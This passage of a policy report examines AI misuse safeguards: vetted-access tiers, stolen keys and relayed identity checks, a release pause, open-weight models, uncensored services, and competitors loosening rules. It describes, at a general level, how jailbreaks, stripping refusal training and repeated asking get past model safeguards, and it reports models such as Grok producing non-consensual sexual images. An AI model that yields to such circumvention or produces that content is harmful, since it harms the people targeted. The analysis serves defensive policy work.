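Under vetted access, users must establish who they are before they can use a model's riskier abilities. Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos works this way. Only vetted organisations can use Mythos, so a jailbreak posted on a forum won't give its readers access to it. But a universal jailbreak for Fable could unlock many of the same abilities, so vetting does not replace the classifiers. Vetting does make strict classifiers easier to justify, because some of the legitimate users they obstruct can apply for Mythos.

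OpenAI has more tiers. It started its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity in February 2026 with automated identity checks and added more tiers later, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now part of a product called Daybreak. The table shows the main differences in late November 2026, as OpenAI described them.

| | No special access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
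|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get it | Any customer | Approved adults and organisations | Approved businesses |
| Typical work | Writing and reviewing secure code | Analysing malware, responding to attacks | Authorised attack tests, research on new flaws |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
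| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Separate approval needed |

OpenAI may ask an organisation about its security expertise and the work it plans to do. It weighs the applicant's identity, the risks, and how much the applicant could contribute to cybersecurity more widely. Signing a contract does not guarantee approval. Individuals must pass a government ID check and the kind of customer checks that banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a physical security key to log in. OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October 2026 to meet the new requirements. Members who don't can keep using ChatGPT with standard safeguards.

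Even after approval, the extra access stays off until someone turns it on, and some refusals remain. Members may test only systems that they own or have permission to test, and they may not resell the access or build it into a product for their own customers.

Independent researchers lose the most. They cannot apply for Daybreak Red, although OpenAI has made a few exceptions. With only Daybreak Blue, even skilled researchers get the same refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra as unvetted users. People under 18 and people without acceptable identity documents cannot join as individuals. Some excluded people with legitimate work may turn to jailbreaks instead, which would give the people who share them a larger audience.

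### Stolen accounts and genuine identities

Criminals can also use other people's accounts. Many, allegedly including the members of Storm-2139, steal API keys, the codes that let a company's software use a model at the company's expense. Anthropic points out that a stolen key is worth money, provides free computing and makes the attack appear to come from the key's owner. The provider may therefore ban the victim first.

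A physical security key stops a thief who has only a password. It may not stop malware that copies the token a computer stores after its owner logs in. One group in Anthropic's report collected such tokens by offering fake discounts on Claude. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also checks that requests sent with an API key come from an approved network address, so a stolen API key alone would not be enough.

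Identity checks have a similar weakness. Another group, which spoke Russian, sent people to imitation websites that passed their details on to a real identity check. The victims completed the check honestly, and the group kept the verified session. The group is known to have targeted exchanges and online marketplaces for fake accounts, but the same trick might work against an AI company.

That group also tried to reach an unreleased Claude model. It attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to the model, all of which failed. These failures are encouraging, but Anthropic can count only the attempts it knows about. Anthropic also found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. However, the public had access to Fable for only about two months of the period the report covers, partly because of the June shutdown, and Mythos had few users.

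Keeping a programme small makes it safer but shuts out more people. If thieves take over 0.1% of approved accounts each year, a programme with 100 accounts would lose an average of one a decade, while one with 10,000 would lose ten a year.

In biology, confirming a user's identity may be little help in deciding whether to grant access. The five biological cases in Anthropic's report involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. A check that only confirmed they were scientists would have let them in. The developer would also have to judge their institutions and the purpose of their research, and that could exclude many harmless projects. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

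Anthropic nevertheless concludes that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological abilities, because the same question can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon, and a classifier cannot detect the user's intent. It also wants to keep some customer data because it could not look for patterns afterwards without it. The covert platform for virologists had used a service that stored no conversations, which helped to hide its work.

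Both measures take away some of users' privacy, since the developer may hold a person's identity documents and a record of their questions. Anthropic limits the burden by asking for identification when it sees signs of abuse, such as resale or use from an unsupported country, so most customers never have to show a document. It bans accounts that fail the check. But a dissident in Iran who uses a VPN could trigger the same check as a government propagandist, and would have much more to fear from handing over a passport. Neither company has published measurements of how well vetting or bans deter misuse.

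### The release pause of November 2026

A developer that doubts its safeguards can also delay a release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that the danger of misuse depends on which safeguards developers build and how they test them. Amodei also discloses that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the reason, that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

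The pause has no end date and depends on classifiers improving to a standard that Anthropic sets. Johnson's article conflates it with a six-week delay that Amodei announced in the same essay. That delay applies to the training of Anthropic's next model, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The pause covers general release, so its wording does not rule out giving a new model to vetted organisations.

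While it lasts, the pause is a stronger barrier than a ban or a classifier, because people cannot use a shared jailbreak on a model they cannot access. Unlike the June shutdown, it also lets existing customers keep what they have. However, legitimate users have to wait for the new models, and the pause does not prevent misuse of models already on sale. Nearly all the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which remained available.

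A pause by one company also gives its competitors a chance to get ahead. Amodei accepts that such delays are costly, but argues that a company can push others towards safer practices by showing that such practices are possible, partly because job candidates and customers notice. He also wants legislation that could require pauses in training across the industry. In early December 2026 it was too soon to tell whether any competitor would hold back a model in response.

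## Switching to models with weaker safeguards

A company's bans, identity checks and release pauses apply only to its own models. Someone Claude refuses can ask another company's chatbot, rent a service advertised as unrestricted, or download a model and run it privately. Similarly, drivers in Rajasthan seem to have avoided fixed checkpoints by taking other roads. The effect of a refusal therefore depends on how good the alternatives are and how many people switch to them.

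### How much harm a refusal prevents

Suppose that a developer's safeguards stop N people who want to carry out computer attacks. Let c be the amount by which the developer's model, without safeguards, would raise each person's chance of success, and let o be the same figure for the best alternative. If a share s of these people switch, the safeguards prevent

N × (c − s × o)

successful attacks. The table uses invented figures, with 1,000 people and a c of 10%.

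| Share who switch | Attacks prevented if the alternative adds 2% | Attacks prevented if it adds 8% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Half | 90 | 60 |
| All | 80 | 20 |

The developer blocks the same 1,000 people in every case, so it could not tell from its count of blocked requests whether it had prevented 100 attacks or 20. If everybody switches, the benefit depends entirely on c − o, the ability people lose by switching.

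### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's files can no longer rely on classifiers, monitoring or bans. Refusal training stays in the model, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that people with the files can often reverse it easily. They can then share the altered copy, which, unlike a shared jailbreak for ChatGPT, will work for as long as anyone keeps it.

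Some open-weight models have weak safeguards even before anyone alters them. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai). Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but government testers found similar weaknesses in other Chinese models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused one of AISI's tasks, the testers got it to comply just by asking again a few times.

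### The gap in ability

The best open-weight models are roughly half a year behind the best closed ones at computer attacks. AISI tested GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June 2026, on 70 short tasks and on a simulated company network that would take an expert about 20 hours to attack. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks, and it matched one released almost seven months earlier on the network. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

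Newer results are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that figure for GLM-5.3, using an index from the research group Epoch AI. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the files for Kimi K3.1 Pro five months later.

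A few months can still make a large difference in ability. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, on the same 20-hour network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models with their safeguards off. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

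An attacker can make up for some of that difference by trying again. If attempts are independent, the chance that Kimi K3 succeeds at least once in ten tries is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

which is about the same as one try with the best closed models. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and a real company might notice the first few attempts. Repetition also helps little with a task that a model cannot do at all. In a test on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target. The strongest models did so for 20 flaws on average.

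Closed models have improved too. In early December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a better-defended network with no deliberately planted way in. With safeguards off, both models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The safeguards on the newest models therefore still restrict abilities that attackers probably couldn't get by switching to other models.

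The evidence on biology is thinner, and AISI warns against applying its cybersecurity results to other subjects. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* described an attempt to make the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" risk level. The margin looked smaller a year later, when SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology as well as cybersecurity, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks, all of which had both peaceful and harmful uses. CAISI also found that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

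### What a delay is worth

If open-weight models catch up with closed models in about five months, a closed model's safeguards keep any particular ability from attackers for only about that long. If an ability would lead to 20 extra attacks a month, a five-month delay prevents 100 attacks, and each extra month prevents another 20.

The delay helps more if defenders use it. According to Fasano and colleagues, organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Once everyone has installed the fix for a flaw, an open-weight model that can find the flaw no longer helps attackers much. Defenders can do less with a few months in biology, where developing a vaccine usually takes far longer than fixing software.

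The harm from open-weight models may also be smaller than test scores suggest. Lambert (2026) argued in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that an accidental public release of Mythos in April would have been more or less fine, because little seemed to have changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. Finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from visitors using the Firefox browser, but an attacker would still have to get people to visit it.

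A month is a short time in which to judge. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October led people to talk about a "Black October", and Lambert admitted being nervous about the earlier prediction but largely stood by it. The disclosures are ambiguous evidence because defenders use the same models to find and repair flaws. If Lambert is right that the harm is modest, both c and o are small, and safeguards on closed models also prevent less harm than their developers think.

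### Luciferus and other uncensored services

People who lack the hardware or skill to run a large model can pay someone else to run one. In August 2026 Sophos found an advertisement on a hacking forum for Luciferus, a chatbot sold as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) gives prices of $35 to $75 a month in the advertisement and $22 to $47.14 on the service's own website. Sophos asked the cheapest version for a program that would let an attacker control someone else's computer, and it supplied code with an explanation in Russian. The researchers did not run the code, so they did not establish whether it worked.

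The seller claimed to have built a model with 120 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Sophos could not confirm this and thought, with low confidence, that Luciferus was based on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. If so, customers are mostly paying for convenience, and they may also be giving up considerable ability. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, the best open-weight models since January 2026 have averaged 8 points below the best closed ones, a lag of four months. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model of about the size claimed for Luciferus, scored 17 points below GPT-5.5, but it dates from August 2025, and a newer model of the same size might do better.

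For a seller, the main advantage of running its own model is stability. Kriminal resells jailbroken access to Grok, so it could stop getting answers if xAI fixed the model or closed the accounts. Luciferus runs its model itself, so no AI company can patch it. Police or a court could still target Luciferus's website and payments, as Microsoft did with the site that Storm-2139 relied on.

Buyers may be unable to tell which kind of service they are getting, because Kriminal's operators make similar promises. Rapid7, a security company, describes many criminal AI services as short-lived or deceptive, but considers the demand real.

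### Looser rules at Grok

For some requests, people can switch to a mainstream product with looser rules. Grok became the best-known example in early 2026, when it produced sexual images of real people. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) reports that Grok made sexualised images for 45 of 55 test prompts. Five days later it did so for 29 of 43, even when reporters told it that the people shown had not consented. With so few prompts, the fall from 82% to 67% could be chance.

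AI Forensics, a non-profit, collected 20,000 images made with Grok and found that 53% of them, more than 10,000, were explicit. Of the explicit images, 81% showed women and 2%, about 200, showed children. The organisation passed material to French regulators under the EU's Digital Services Act so that they could check whether it was child sexual abuse material.

Someone who wants a fake nude loses little by switching from ChatGPT to Grok, so in the formula o is close to c. A refusal by ChatGPT therefore stops only people who don't bother to switch. Regulators have more power over Grok than over an open-weight model because xAI still controls it. Stricter safeguards on Grok would also make other companies' refusals more effective, since users would have fewer easy alternatives.

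### How many people switch

The evidence that people switch models because of safeguards is mostly anecdotal, so it shows that switching happens but not how often. Cisco Talos saw one attacker move to an uncensored model after a refusal. ReliaQuest, another security company, reviewed dark-web forums and found some criminals moving to uncensored open-weight models, while others manipulated or jailbroke mainstream ones.

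Usage figures are much larger but don't show why people use these models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, which hosts open models, handles more than 40 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) a day. That is twice the volume that OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March. Most Fireworks customers probably want a cheaper model rather than a less restricted one. In AISI's tests, a full-length attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

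Criminals still seek out closed models, which suggests that switching to open-weight ones has drawbacks. Kriminal's operators rented Grok, Trim built an attack tool on Claude Opus, and thieves steal keys to commercial models, although all of them could have downloaded an open-weight model for free. They may want a more capable model, or may not want to run one themselves.

Displacement was also incomplete in other settings. Moving the checkpoints in Rajasthan cut night accidents without consistently affecting neighbouring police areas, and more members than expected left Reddit altogether after the site banned two hateful forums. But opening another chatbot takes less effort than finding another route, so a larger share of AI users may switch. A developer could learn more by recording when it tightened a classifier and comparing use of less restricted models before and after. It would have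 to compare particular kinds of request, because changes in total use would mostly reflect prices and new releases.

### Matching a competitor's safeguards

A less restricted model can also tempt other developers to relax their own rules. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit research group. In October 2025, at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to the risk their models add beyond what competitors' models already pose. They were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

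OpenAI's framework said the company might lower its safeguards if it could confirm that another developer had released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would also have to judge that lowering them did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. The last condition is weak if the other developer has almost no safeguards.

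The reasoning behind such clauses is that strict safeguards achieve little when people can get the same help elsewhere. In the formula, s is then 1 and o equals c. Williams and colleagues doubt that this holds for misuse. Criminals may not know which model is the least restricted, or may find an open-weight model hard to set up, and either would keep s below 1. In the earlier example, if half the people switch to a model that adds 8%, removing the safeguards would allow 60 more attacks. Two models with different strengths may also be more useful together than either alone, so a second unrestricted model can add risk even when someone already has the first.

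A company also has to judge its competitor's model and safeguards from outside, and it has a commercial reason to conclude that its own safeguards are unnecessary. Williams and colleagues warn that one careless developer could set off a "race to the bottom", or that many small concessions could add up unnoticed. If six companies in turn each accepted a 5% increase in total risk, that risk would rise by 34%.

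In some areas of law, the argument that others were already causing the harm may not protect a company. Williams and colleagues use the analogy of a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet some courts would hold all of the owners liable. The same could apply to companies whose AI models each contribute to fake sexual images of one person.

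Developers have since loosened some safeguards and tightened others. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (March 2026) reported that Anthropic had narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model, and described a wider loosening under competitive pressure. But Anthropic's release pause in November and OpenAI's stricter biology safeguards for GPT-6 Astra were moves towards greater caution.
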